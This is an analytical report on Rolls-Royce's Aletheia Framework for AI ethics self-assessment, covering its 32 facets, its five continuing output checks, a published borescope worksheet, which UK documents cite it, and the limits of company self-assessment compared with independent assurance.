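# Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework in UK AI governance and assurance

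## What the Aletheia Framework asks an organisation to do

The Aletheia Framework is a free checklist and monitoring process for the ethics and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI). Rolls-Royce, the British maker of aircraft engines and power systems, published it in December 2020 and released version 2.0 a year later. An organisation considering using an AI system works through a one-page checklist of 32 points, which Rolls-Royce calls facets, and writes down its evidence on each before deciding whether to go ahead. Once the system is running, the organisation keeps testing the system's results with five checks. Lee Glazier, who led the company's assurance work on data and later became its Head of Digital Integrity, built the framework with his team.

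AI assurance means gathering, evaluating and communicating evidence about whether an AI system deserves trust. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The aim is justified trust, which means trust in a system that is trustworthy. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, warned that people can trust a system that does not deserve it and run the risks, or mistrust a sound one and lose its benefits. The Aletheia Framework is a tool for first-party assurance, or self-assessment, in which the organisation that builds or runs a system does the checking. Third-party assurance comes from a body independent of both the system's maker and those who rely on the result.

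The framework began with a proposal inside the company to let robots inspect critical engine components. Rolls-Royce (2020) described this as an "internal assurance challenge" in which staff had to justify using AI at all, and then show why anyone should trust the results. In a later interview, UNSW Business School's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Glazier started instead with worry about job losses from automation. The two accounts probably describe the same proposal, since a robot that inspects components does an inspector's job. Glazier thought that keeping people on manual inspections in dark rooms was harder to defend than automating the work, provided the AI was at least as good, and that the company then had to look after the people whose jobs changed. His team drew up the framework with the human resources, ethics, data science and manufacturing engineering departments, and with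 unions and works councils.

The team borrowed the framework's principles from existing guidance. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* lists the European Union's ethics guidelines, the Asilomar AI Principles (a short list from a 2017 conference of AI researchers), a draft report by a European Parliament committee and a paper by the consultancy GoodCorporation. Glazier complained that such guidance was too long, saying that "no data scientist is going to read all 100 pages". His team condensed it and added the company's product safety principles for jet engines.

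### The 32 facets

Each facet is one row of a worksheet. The row gives a context, such as "Export Control", a short ethical principle, and the action the organisation must take. Rolls-Royce's booklet *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* lists all 32 facets under three headings.

Facets 1 to 9 cover social impact. Under facet 1, the organisation must show that the AI improves the well-being of employees or the public, for example through safer work. Facet 2 requires a business case "additional to 1. (or instead of)" that benefit, so an organisation can pass on competitiveness alone as long as the project is not "just 'AI for the sake of AI'". The organisation must also mark where the human's part ends and the machine's begins, and analyse job changes early with human resources and employees or their representatives. It must look for chances to retrain or redeploy people, and warn suppliers whose business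 the technology might damage. Under facet 9, if the AI makes a human skill redundant, the organisation must consider whether to keep that skill alive anyway.

Accuracy and trust covers facets 10 to 21. It opens with a formal analysis of risks to human safety. Facets 11 and 12 require a record of where the algorithms and training data came from, so that engineers can trace a later fault to its source. The organisation must state "the hierarchy of decision making" between human and AI, and show both the predicted and the achieved improvement of the AI's forecasts or decisions over a person's. Facet 15, on bias in training data, sensibly makes an exception for systems that look for rare anomalies. These may need a deliberately skewed training set, because a representative sample would contain too few anomalies. Facets 16 to 20 are the five continuing checks.

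The last eleven facets come under governance. Five concern personal data, and others deal with confidential information and cyber security. One requires an export control manager to approve the data flows, which matters because the company supplies armed forces. Facet 30 requires "a business owner clearly identified" who is accountable for what the system does, while facet 31 makes the developer and tester jointly responsible for the algorithm. The final facet requires a risk assessment before anyone transfers what one AI system has learned to another.

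Nearly all of these are tasks with no pass mark. Facet 10, for example, requires a risk analysis but does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two organisations could complete it in good faith and accept quite different hazards.

### Evidence and sign-off

Rolls-Royce accepts many kinds of evidence, such as a prose explanation, a link to an existing document, a code library or a data store. According to the FAQ, the evidence must be robust enough for "the individual reviewing and signing off an AI product" to judge that the organisation will uphold the principle once the AI is in use. The FAQ does not specify that individual's job title or require them to be independent of the project. Rolls-Royce's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the launch announcement, makes "executives and boards" responsible for providing evidence. The framework's home page, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*,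 adds that an organisation can use the evidence with "approvers, stakeholders or auditors". Only a few facets name a specific approver, such as the export control manager or an IT security expert.

An organisation may mark a facet as not applicable if it gives a clear reason. Rolls-Royce accepts that some facets may be irrelevant to the product, disproportionate at that stage of its life, or beyond what a small firm can currently do. If trade secrets prevent a full answer, the organisation decides what to leave out and explains the gap in the evidence column. This approach is looser than the booklet, which describes the 32 points as challenges that "must be satisfied" before an organisation deems its project trustworthy and ethical. In practice the looser reading applies, and much depends on the quality of the reasons given.

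Glazier told UNSW Business School that Rolls-Royce staff first answer screening questions about a project's ethical impact, and that only about a tenth of one per cent of projects go on to the full framework. The booklet contains no screening questions, so an outside organisation has to decide for itself which projects need the full framework.

### Five checks on a running system

The five continuing checks exist because a system that passed every facet at launch can still go wrong later. TechInformed reported a conference talk in which Glazier illustrated them with Rolls-Royce's engine monitoring service, where AI searches flight data for anomalies and alerts an engineer.

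1. The sense check (facet 16) compares each output with the range of outputs that engineers would expect. A reading far outside the range raises a flag.
2. The known-answer test (facet 17) feeds the system data for which the organisation already holds approved outputs. Rolls-Royce's monitoring service does this every 12 minutes with data from half a million flights, and the answer must match to ten decimal places.
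3. The independent check (facet 18) puts a proportion of the same data through a different, already approved method and compares the results. The second method can be another algorithm or a person.
4. The comprehensiveness check (facet 19) is a count. If a set has 60 components and the system has assessed 58, two are missing.
5. The data transmission check (facet 20) guards against corruption on the way. The booklet suggests a cyclic redundancy check: the sender calculates a short code from the data, the receiver calculates it again, and a mismatch means that something changed in transit.

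In the third check, "independent" means independent of the algorithm. The same company, or even the same team, can run both methods, so the check is not third-party assurance.

Together the checks can reveal wrong outputs, missing outputs, damaged data and drift, a change over time that makes a system's outputs depart from its expected performance. Glazier argued that a malfunctioning system could hardly produce the right answer to ten decimal places. This is convincing evidence that the software isn't broken, but weaker evidence that the system will handle future flights correctly, because the test repeats an exercise with a known answer. If engines start to behave in ways the test data never covered, the sense check and the independent check have to detect it, because those two work on live results.

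None of the five checks identifies the cause of a problem. Rolls-Royce says in the FAQ that the framework "won't tell you what exactly has gone wrong", only that something has. This is because the framework examines the algorithm's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings, which protects trade secrets and allows the same checks to be used after each model update. To find the cause, engineers must carry out a separate investigation, which would start from the provenance records under facets 11 and 12.

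Bias is harder for the checks to detect than malfunction, although the launch announcement says that they detect both "if comprehensively applied". They could plausibly detect bias that develops after launch and moves the outputs away from the approved ones. But if the approved answers and the second method share the AI's bias from the start, all five checks will pass, and only the earlier facets on algorithms and training data might reveal it. The booklet also sets no frequency, sample size or error threshold for any of the five checks, so their strength depends on the numbers each organisation chooses.

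### A worked example: the Intelligent Borescope

A borescope is a thin camera that an inspector feeds into an engine to look at parts such as turbine blades without taking the engine apart. The work is slow and unpleasant. Inspectors climb inside the fan case, sometimes in 50-degree heat, and turn the engine by hand. Rolls-Royce's Intelligent Borescope uses a neural network to pick out features in the images, and the inspector adjusts or approves its selections. Rolls-Royce has published its completed version 2.0 worksheet for the tool, with an evidence entry beside each facet.

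Facet 4 covers jobs, the worry behind the framework. It requires organisations to analyse job changes early, with human resources and with employees or their representatives. Rolls-Royce answered that there were "no changes on the manpower" because the inspection still takes two operators, who cross-check each other. It added that it had communicated the method to "wider groups" and reviewed it under an external marketing campaign. This is reassuring in substance, but Rolls-Royce mentioned neither human resources nor a union in the entry.

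For facet 14, which covers improvement over a human, the company reported that processing time fell by more than 75 per cent compared with the old manual process. Rolls-Royce's *Harnessing the power of AI to deliver more Intelligent Engine inspections*, a feature on the product, reports a drop from 90 minutes to 10 for particular inspections. However, the facet concerns the quality of the insight, and the entry has no figures on whether inspectors find more damage, or measure it better, with the tool than without it.

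The answer on facet 19, which covers the count of assessments, closely matches the question. The tool notifies the inspector if there are fewer checks than components in the set, and it uses red and green to distinguish items under review from approved ones.

Facet 30 requires a named business owner with ultimate accountability, but the entry names nobody. It states that the inspector reviews the detected features and makes the final decision on the engine, but it does not state who is accountable for the tool if it misleads many inspectors in the same way.

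The published worksheet has no column for the reviewer's decision or signature, so a reader cannot tell who accepted the entry on facet 30, or whether anyone sent it back. It therefore lacks the conclusion that ends an assurance engagement in the scheme the CDEI adopted from accounting. The project did go ahead. Rolls-Royce planned to deliver the first app to two customers in 2021, and a later product page, Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method*, presents an enhanced version as current.

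The rest of the sheet is uneven. The five personal data facets are all marked "No Personal data used", which is how the not-applicable rule is meant to be used. Facet 8, on communication with employees and others, is missing, with no reason given. Facet 11 requires an assessment of the algorithms for bias, but Rolls-Royce wrote only that development follows its software standards. Several other entries refer to internal documents, including a risk review, that outsiders cannot inspect.

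### Version 2.0 and the company's wider system

The main addition in version 2.0 was a bias assessment tool. Caroline Gorski, who ran the company's data unit, announced it in *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December* (2021) as a new module by Glazier, alongside changes in response to outside critique. It guides users through identifying, assessing and mitigating the risk of bias in an AI system's requirements, algorithms and data sets. The tool is a pre-configured Excel spreadsheet based on an existing method for managing risk in complex and novel systems (Rolls-Royce, 2021). Before the release, the company also tried the framework with users in music and cancer care.

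The new spreadsheet fills a gap in the first version of Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*, in which facet 11 required only a statement of where the algorithms came from. Version 2.0 adds an assessment for bias or discrimination to that facet and points to the spreadsheet. Facet 12 now requires good-quality training data that represents the cases the system will encounter. These additions are slightly at odds with the company's repeated statement that the framework does not scrutinise algorithms.

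Other edits widened the framework or made it easier to use outside an engine factory. Facet 1 now includes benefits to the general public, where the first version mentioned only employees. Facet 10 used to require a process failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how each step can fail and how serious the result would be. Any formal risk analysis now satisfies it. The independent check, which previously had to use "the same data", now needs only a proportion of it. This makes it more practical for a person to do the check, but also makes rare errors more likely to be missed.

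One change in version 2.0 looks like a mistake. The first version had a separate cyber security facet, under which a certified IT security expert assessed and approved all systems. In version 2.0, facet 29 repeats the text of facet 28, on confidential information, and the word "certified" no longer appears in either. The borescope team evidently had the older wording in mind, since their entry for facet 29 is about the assessment of "all systems".

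Inside Rolls-Royce, the framework is the ethics and trust component of the Digital Product Integrity Passport, a part of the company's management system that the FAQ describes as "a suite of assurance checks and processes". When Rolls-Royce published version 2.0, it was still extending the passport across the business, to AI for supply chain management and engineering design as well as to products for customers. An organisation that downloads the framework does not get the rest of the passport.

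Glazier did not regard the free Aletheia Framework as enough for AI that acts on its own where an error could kill people. He told UNSW Business School about a set of six frameworks, with the Aletheia Framework covering ethics and the other five intended to open "a route to certification of AI" in safety-critical settings. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Lee Glazier*, he developed a governance system called QA4AI for fully automated applications of this kind. The borescope AI never had to meet that standard, because an inspector approves what it detects and decides what happens to the engine.

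## Which UK documents cite the framework and which do not

The CDEI's roadmap of December 2021, the UK's first plan for an AI assurance industry, does not mention Rolls-Royce or the Aletheia Framework. Searches of the government's later portfolio of assurance techniques found no entry for the framework. The UK sources that mention it are a resource library for public services in Wales, an education institute that has since closed, and Rolls-Royce itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the framework in an international catalogue, using the company's own words.

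### The 2021 roadmap

The CDEI published the roadmap in a short version for decision makers and an extended version with more research and examples. By then the Aletheia Framework had been free to download for a year. The short version does not mention the framework or Rolls-Royce anywhere, including its diagrams and 25 footnotes. Neither name appears in the extended version's searchable text. Several of its tables are images that cannot be searched, but they probably repeat the short version's three-column summary, which contains neither name.

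The launch publicity did not feature Rolls-Royce either. CDEI's press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, quotes two ministers, a director at Twitter, and officials from the Confederation of British Industry, the British Standards Institution and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The CDEI had also run pilot projects with University College London researchers and private companies that it did not name. Rolls-Royce could have been one of those companies, but nothing suggests that it was.

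The CDEI was willing to cite companies' own initiatives. Its footnotes in the short version cite Microsoft's payments to people who report security flaws and Twitter's contest for finding bias in an algorithm. The same document gives aviation as an example of an industry where quality assurance throughout the supply chain prevents fatal accidents. Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines, so its AI checklist would have been relevant there.

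The extended version describes nine assurance techniques and gives an example of each.

| Technique | What it does | The CDEI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on people, rights or the environment | Canada's Algorithm Impact Assessment, a mandatory questionnaire for government departments with 48 risk and 33 mitigation questions |
| Impact evaluation | Examines those effects after the system is in use | The human rights assessment that CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee on AI, was preparing |
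| Risk assessment | Looks for risks to the business itself | Holistic AI, a UK company with an automated risk platform |
| Bias audit | Checks inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Etiq AI, a software platform for insurers, lenders and technology firms |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies or the law | ForHumanity, a non-profit with a framework for independent audits |
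| Certification | Has an independent body attest that a product or organisation meets a standard | The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute, which certifies AI systems against OECD principles |
| Conformity assessment | Checks a product against its specification before it goes on sale | The UK medicines regulator's programme on software and AI in medical devices |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against set benchmarks | Fiddler, a platform that monitors models and alerts users to drift in the data |
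| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement | Imandra, an automated reasoning engine |

Every example is either a public authority's scheme or a tool for checking other people's AI, and none is a checklist that a manufacturer wrote for its own use and then gave away. The closest example elsewhere in the document is an "AI explainability statement" that Healthily, the maker of an AI symptom checker, submitted to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, in September 2021. CDEI notes that it was the first such statement the regulator received.

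Aletheia would have suited more than one row of the table. Its social impact facets resemble an impact assessment, and its five continuing checks are meant to detect the same kind of drift as Fiddler's platform. The CDEI did not explain its choices. A likely reason for omitting Aletheia is that the CDEI wanted to build a market of independent assurance providers and doubted that companies' checks on themselves would be enough, so a free self-assessment form did little to support its case. Alternatively, the team may not have thought of Aletheia.

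This result covers only the roadmap. It doesn't cover the separate AI assurance guide that the CDEI published alongside it, which has more detail on the techniques, or the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which the government promised the roadmap. A claim that either of those documents cites Aletheia should quote the passage.

### The portfolio of assurance techniques

The government's portfolio is a searchable collection of case studies on GOV.UK, and the framework fits more naturally there than in a policy paper. The portfolio began when techUK and CDEI used an online survey form, *AI Assurance case studies*, to ask for real-world uses of assurance techniques in different sectors, to collect in an online repository. It opened on 7 June 2023, and CDEI's launch post, *From principles to practice* (2023), invited further submissions from organisations in all sectors.

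The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry now responsible for AI assurance policy, still takes submissions by email. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* says that officials match each case study to the five principles in the government's white paper on AI regulation: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. Entries can include a method's weaknesses. For example, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* notes in its limitations section that the method takes considerable organisational capacity and relies on suppliers who may not want to share everything with a government customer.

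DSIT says that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". An Aletheia entry would therefore show that somebody had submitted a case study and that officials thought it a useful illustration, but not that the government had tested or recommended the framework.

A Rolls-Royce entry in the portfolio is unlikely but not ruled out. Two web searches found none, and GOV.UK's technical page on the format, *Document type*, shows the titles of only ten of the 75 entries, none of them from Rolls-Royce.

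If there is no entry, the simplest explanation is that Rolls-Royce never submitted one. Nothing indicates that officials turned the company down, and the framework would have been eligible. The portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, lists manufacturing as a sector and "procedural" as a type of approach, which fairly describes a 32-point worksheet. Other companies have entries about their own products, such as FairNow's entry for its AI governance platform.

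### The listings for Welsh public services

Two listings from early 2024 are the closest the framework comes to a recommendation within the UK public sector. Both are on Knowledge Hub, a platform where people in public services share material. Knowledge Hub's *Digital Sharing Hub* describes the group containing the listings as open to anyone providing devolved public services in Wales. The group started in January 2024 and has 143 members. Once the hub approves their request to join, members can upload resources from their own organisation or elsewhere.

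The first listing, *Rolls Royce Aletheia Governance Framework*, is dated 24 January and is two sentences long. In it, Thomas (2024) called the framework "a clear, 32-step process that any organisation can follow", which is close to the company's own pitch. James (2024) published a fuller entry under the same title three weeks later. James linked to the booklet, listed the topics it covers and advised readers to refer to it when designing projects that involve AI. James also noted, on the source's credibility, that Rolls-Royce is a private company with business interests in AI.

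That note is more careful than anything in the company's publicity and is sensible advice for a council or health board using the booklet. But these are members' uploads to a shared library, and they are not proof that the Welsh Government adopted the framework or that any public body in Wales has completed the worksheet.

The day after the fuller listing, the same member added the UK government's portfolio as a separate resource, *Portfolio of AI assurances techniques* (James, 2024). Each listing has the tag "Guidance" or "Case study" among others, and a quick reader could easily mistake the company's booklet for part of the government's collection.

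### The OECD catalogue

On the portfolio page, DSIT refers readers who want to know more about assurance tools to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. The catalogue includes an entry titled *Aletheia Framework™*, but DSIT's referral does not name the framework.

The entry starts with "We developed", so Rolls-Royce evidently wrote the description. It calls the framework "light-touch" and reports uses in education, cancer care and a music start-up, with links to videos of about three minutes each. It also reports that AI developers, whom it doesn't name, found that the framework "aided their innovation". The catalogue has a space for outside users to describe their experience of a tool, but Aletheia's is empty. The OECD includes a disclaimer that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools.

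DSIT also planned for the OECD catalogue to carry the case studies from the UK portfolio. There is no sign that Aletheia's entry came through the government. It contains the company's text and has no case studies attached.

In the entry, Rolls-Royce recommends a paper in the journal *Clinical Oncology* as further reading but doesn't explain how the paper uses the framework. This recommendation is weak evidence that cancer specialists have adopted the framework, and a journal article would not count as a government citation.

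### The credit from an education institute

The framework's best-documented influence on another organisation's work is in education. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education was a temporary body outside government that Anthony Seldon, Priya Lakhani and Rose Luckin conceived in 2018. Its funders included Microsoft and the publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill. University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education* records that the institute has finished its work and closed.

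The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's final report, *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, was published in early 2021 for people who buy and use AI in schools, colleges and other places of learning. The report does not mention Rolls-Royce, but according to the OECD entry, its annex states that the framework's structure "was informed and influenced by The Aletheia Framework by Rolls-Royce". The University of Buckingham lists the annex as a separate document.

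The education framework credits Aletheia for its structure alone, which seems about right. Each of its rows leads from an objective to a criterion and then to a question the school must answer, much as each Aletheia facet leads from a principle to an action and then to evidence. It has 33 criteria, one more than Aletheia has facets. The content came from elsewhere. The institute held expert interviews between March and July 2020, eight roundtables that autumn and a summit of more than 200 people in November. Nearly all of this took place before Rolls-Royce published its framework in December.

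The Institute for Ethical AI in Education also had buyers question suppliers, a role with no equivalent in Rolls-Royce's worksheet. In Aletheia, the organisation that wants to use the AI records its own evidence. Eleven of the criteria in the education version instruct schools to insist that suppliers provide information or carry out reviews. Suppliers must, for instance, show what they did to reduce bias and disclose any trade-off they made between accuracy and explainability. The institute expected a supplier's failure to provide such information to affect purchasing decisions quickly.

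### Rolls-Royce's own account of its reach

Most of the enthusiasm for the framework comes from its publisher. In the launch announcement, Rolls-Royce told businesses that once they had fully implemented the checks, they could "assure themselves that their AI projects are fair, trustworthy and ethical". In the FAQ, Rolls-Royce describes a peer review by outside experts from big technology companies, the pharmaceutical and car industries, law and academia. It reports that all of them said they had seen nothing as concise and practical, or as advanced on trustworthiness. The company doesn't name the reviewers or quote their comments, so readers can't verify this account.

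Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce also gave evidence in 2021 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of Parliament. Her evidence was her own view and does not represent the position of Parliament or the government.

The most informative example of outside use is Musiio, a music start-up. Some of the steps were too expensive for a firm of its size or did not apply so early in its life, and Rolls-Royce suggests that it could return to them later. The example is evidence that a firm outside heavy industry has worked through the list, but it also shows that one of the few named users did not complete every step.

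The number of other organisations using the framework is unknown, and neither the FAQ nor the OECD entry gives a figure for users or downloads. The Creative Commons licence requires those who build their own version to give credit, but a company could fill in the worksheet for every AI project without leaving any public trace. Even a large number of downloads would not show that anyone had filled it in.

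## Whether a company's own checklist is good evidence of trustworthy AI

An organisation that fills in the Aletheia worksheet both writes the answers and decides whether they are good enough. Rolls-Royce believes that an honest organisation can learn a lot this way. In its extended roadmap, which did not discuss Aletheia, the CDEI argued that self-assessment often gives outsiders too little reason to trust a system. Both positions can be right, because a carefully completed worksheet can help people inside a company decide whether to use an AI system but is weak evidence for anyone outside who can't inspect the material behind it.

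### The case for self-assessment

The best argument for Aletheia is that busy people might use it. Glazier told UNSW Business School that the first reaction inside Rolls-Royce was probably "Oh no, not another piece of governance". A one-page checklist preceded by screening questions overcomes that reaction more easily than a hundred pages of principles. A project team also has to supply evidence, not just agree that AI should be fair. Rolls-Royce says in the FAQ that, in December 2020, no other framework went far enough in practical terms.

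The people who build a system also tend to know most about how it can fail. The CDEI partly accepted this. It wrote that assurance depends on knowledge of the setting as well as the technology, and gave banks' in-house checks on their financial models as a case where internal expertise makes sense. Rolls-Royce's *Our AI ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture* lists the habits the company carried over from engines to AI, including caution, open challenge and learning from experience. This is plausible for Rolls-Royce, but another organisation won't acquire that culture by downloading the worksheet. Engine makers also developed their habits under regulators who certify engines, so their safety record can't be credited to self-assessment alone.

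According to Glazier, older staff saw the trade unions' part in the framework as a point in its favour. Talking to employees early can still change how a system divides work between people and machines, which an auditor would struggle to do once the system is finished. *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology*, a Manchester Cancer Research Centre article on a version for cancer care, calls the framework "unique" for considering the workforce.

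The CDEI conceded that companies may refuse outside audits for fear of losing trade secrets. Rolls-Royce's method avoids this problem by checking what goes into an algorithm and what comes out. This check is imperfect, but it is more useful than a thorough one that a company would refuse.

### The case for independent checking

The CDEI divided the task of building justified trust into an information problem, finding out whether a system is trustworthy, and a communication problem, convincing the people who rely on it. Self-assessment can solve the first problem without solving the second, because the company gains from a favourable result and an outsider can't tell whether that result reflects the system or the company's interests. For this reason the CDEI thought that "in many cases" a company's own checks would not be enough.

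Early demand for AI assurance came mainly from concern about reputation, and many services concentrated on the risks most likely to embarrass a client. The CDEI warned that this could lead to ethics washing, in which companies use assurance mainly to look good and leave the real risks unaddressed. A company could do this without faking any tests, by choosing which ones to run.

There is no good evidence that Rolls-Royce did this with Aletheia. It publicised the framework heavily, but it also published a borescope worksheet with a missing row and several thin answers. A company interested only in its image would probably have fixed those flaws first.

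The CDEI's point about standards also weakens the case for outside auditors. It described existing AI audits as closer to "advisory" services, because auditors had no commonly accepted standards and relied heavily on their own judgement. So when Rolls-Royce published its framework in 2020, the realistic alternative was often a consultant's opinion rather than a certificate with an agreed meaning. Independent assessors can also fail, and the CDEI's examples include the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

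Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, were more critical of companies that rely on "internal, unaccountable AI ethics standards". They wanted incentives for assurance based on accepted standards and regulation. The article does not discuss Aletheia. All six authors disclosed that they worked for Holistic AI, which sells AI assurance and is the CDEI's example of a risk assessment provider. Their employer would benefit from more outside checking, just as Rolls-Royce benefits from a good opinion of its framework, so the claims of both call for similar caution.

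### Aletheia and the five elements of assurance

The accounting model that the CDEI adopted has five elements: three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. Neither the CDEI nor Rolls-Royce has applied them to Aletheia, so the judgements that follow are this report's own.

The three parties are whoever is responsible for the system, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who relies on the result. With Aletheia, all three can belong to the same company. The person who signs off the evidence comes closest to a practitioner, but need not be independent of the project. Rolls-Royce's own practice seems better than the framework's rules. Glazier, who works in governance, told UNSW Business School that staff "know that I'm going to be looking at that project". A Rolls-Royce board that relies on his opinion therefore has something like a three-party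 arrangement. An airline that relies on it doesn't, because he works for the seller, and a small firm that downloads the worksheet may have nobody in his position.

The subject matter must be something that different people could identify and evaluate consistently. A single AI project is easy to identify, but some facets in the Rolls-Royce booklet are easier to evaluate consistently than others. Whether a system uses personal data (facet 22) is a matter of fact, but two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether the organisation has "fully understood" the system's effects on human behaviour, as facet 3 requires. The organisation also decides which facets apply, which gives it some control over what the reviewer examines.

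Criteria are the weakest element, because most facets have no pass mark. ForHumanity, the non-profit whose audit framework the CDEI used as an example, holds that an auditable rule should be binary, measurable, open source, based on consensus and possible to implement. Most of the facets are possible to implement, but few are both binary and measurable. The CDEI added that where an assessment is subjective, the people relying on it should set the criteria or at least agree to them. This makes the unions' involvement more valuable, because employees rely on the facets about jobs and their representatives helped to shape them. Rolls-Royce describes no similar role for airlines or passengers, and its unions' agreement doesn't extend to other companies that adopt the worksheet.

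Aletheia does best on evidence. Every applicable facet needs an entry, and the five checks keep producing results for as long as the system runs, while an annual audit covers only a sample. The quality of the evidence is less certain. Accountants require it to be relevant and reliable, but the borescope team answered a facet about better insight with a figure for speed. Reliability also depends on how hard the evidence would be to fake. Rolls-Royce accepts dated logs of known-answer tests, which would take some effort to fake, but it also accepts reassuring paragraphs, which take none.

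The fifth element is a conclusion that conveys how much assurance the user has obtained. In the booklet, an organisation may "deem" its own project trustworthy once it has satisfied the 32 challenges, but the booklet doesn't explain what happens when an answer is poor. A few facets include a barrier, such as the export control manager's approval, but on many others a team could honestly record a bad result and carry on. In the launch announcement, Rolls-Royce requires executives and boards to show that they have "rigorously considered" the facets, but this doesn't oblige them to stop a project because of what they find.

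Rolls-Royce's public material describes no project that the framework halted. Companies rarely advertise cancelled projects, so there may have been some. One such example would be better evidence that the reviews affect decisions than any number of successful launches.

Outsiders may never see the conclusion, because Rolls-Royce does not require organisations to publish their worksheets. It offers three examples, from Musiio, the cancer care adaptation and the borescope, and only the borescope one is for a Rolls-Royce product. The company deserves credit for publishing that worksheet, since outsiders could not otherwise have found the gaps in it.

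Barrance and colleagues would probably object to using this test. They doubted that accounting and cyber security were good models for AI assurance, because both are mature industries with a narrower scope, and they feared that standards would change too slowly to keep up with new technology. That is a good reason not to expect an AI checklist to be as precise as accounting. But people relying on a self-assessment still need to know who judged it and what that person decided, however fast the technology changes.

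### Whether testing outputs is enough

The CDEI gave some support to Rolls-Royce's approach of checking outputs continuously. It wrote that complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless people constantly monitor and maintain them. A certificate is also of little use if engineers have retrained the model since it was issued.

But output checks don't resolve another of the CDEI's objections, that performance testing shows whether a system meets its requirements, not whether the requirements are right. The CDEI noted that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors. Suppose engineers design an inspection tool to ignore cracks below a certain length, and some of those cracks turn out to be dangerous. The tool could still pass all five checks, because its outputs fall within the expected range and match the answers the same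 engineers approved. The risk analysis under facet 10 might catch the mistake, but the people who wrote the requirement may also carry out the analysis, and an outsider is more likely to question the crack length.

Using a person for the independent check also has a weakness, because a checker who sees the AI's answer first may just agree with it. Marianne Aznar, a radiotherapy physicist who worked with Rolls-Royce on the cancer care version, told the Manchester Cancer Research Centre about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer once it seems to perform well. She thought radiotherapy staff still had to review everything the software produced, even though this took almost as long as doing the work from scratch.

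In September 2020, Rolls-Royce announced that its checking system "prevents biases from developing in algorithms undetected". By the December launch, it had qualified the claim by adding that organisations must apply the checks comprehensively, which made the claim easier to defend.

### The assumption of good intent

Rolls-Royce says in the FAQ that the framework "assumes positive intent" and some awareness of safety. It also assumes that whoever builds the AI already has clear explanations of why it is ethical and trustworthy. The company adds that if an organisation does the assessment superficially, "there will be little value gained".

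This candid statement concedes much of the CDEI's case. Outsiders want assurance largely because they can't see a company's intentions. A diligent company and a cynical one could produce similar worksheets, and nothing in the process reliably distinguishes them. The assumption about explanations is also odd, because a builder who can already explain why a system is trustworthy needs a checklist least.

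In fairness, most checklists work this way. A pilot's checklist is for a pilot who wants to land safely but might forget a step, and it would be useless against sabotage. Aletheia is similarly useful because it can remind a well-meaning team to talk to human resources, record where its data came from and name somebody who is accountable.

In the booklet's foreword, Warren East, then chief executive, wrote that organisations following the framework "can be sure that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical". On its download page, however, Rolls-Royce disclaims any warranty of the guide's accuracy, completeness or fitness for purpose. Such disclaimers are routine for free material, but a customer whose supplier mentions Aletheia should understand that Rolls-Royce has not checked the supplier's answers and does not guarantee the questions.

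### What the licence permits

Rolls-Royce released the framework under the Creative Commons Attribution-NoDerivatives 4.0 licence. Anyone may copy and share the framework, even commercially, as long as they credit the company. They may also change it for their own use, but they need permission to distribute the changed version.

In the FAQ, however, Rolls-Royce invites organisations to use Aletheia as inspiration for "building their own ethics and trustworthiness framework", with a credit. This is compatible with the licence if the new framework borrows ideas but not wording, because copyright generally doesn't protect ideas. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education did roughly this, borrowing the structure and writing its own criteria. Anyone who wants to publish a modified version of Aletheia needs the company's agreement. The cancer specialists developed their version with Rolls-Royce,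 which now offers the worksheet on its site.

The restriction stops someone from deleting the awkward facets and circulating the rest as a new edition, but it also makes improvement depend on Rolls-Royce. A hospital that notices the duplicated wording in the cyber security facet can correct its own copy but can't circulate the corrected booklet. An industry body wanting to add pass marks would have to put them in a separate document. This dependence doesn't fit well with East's description of the framework as "a new global standard". Rolls-Royce alone decides what goes into the next version of Aletheia, whereas global technical standards, as the CDEI explained, come from an open process based on consensus.

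### Peer review and outside scrutiny

Rolls-Royce's main reply to doubts about its framework is that outside experts reviewed it before publication. However, the company's descriptions of the reviewers differ. In September 2020, Rolls-Royce listed experts from big technology firms, the car and pharmaceutical industries, universities and government. In the December announcement, healthcare replaced the car industry. The FAQ for version 2.0 lists the car industry again and adds law, but leaves out government and healthcare. These may be loose summaries of one group of unnamed experts.

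According to the FAQ, the reviewers compared Aletheia "with their own versions". If the company's account is accurate, this is decent evidence that Aletheia was ahead of what the reviewers' organisations had in 2020. It isn't evidence that the framework catches bad systems, because the experts reviewed the questions, and an expert can approve questions without seeing how anyone answers them.

The company also asked for criticism. Gorski wrote in 2021 that the framework "clearly doesn't have all the answers" and that version 2.0 would take account of the criticism Rolls-Royce had received. By then people had downloaded the first version nearly 2,000 times. Rolls-Royce did not publish this criticism alongside the new version, so readers can't tell which suggestions it rejected.

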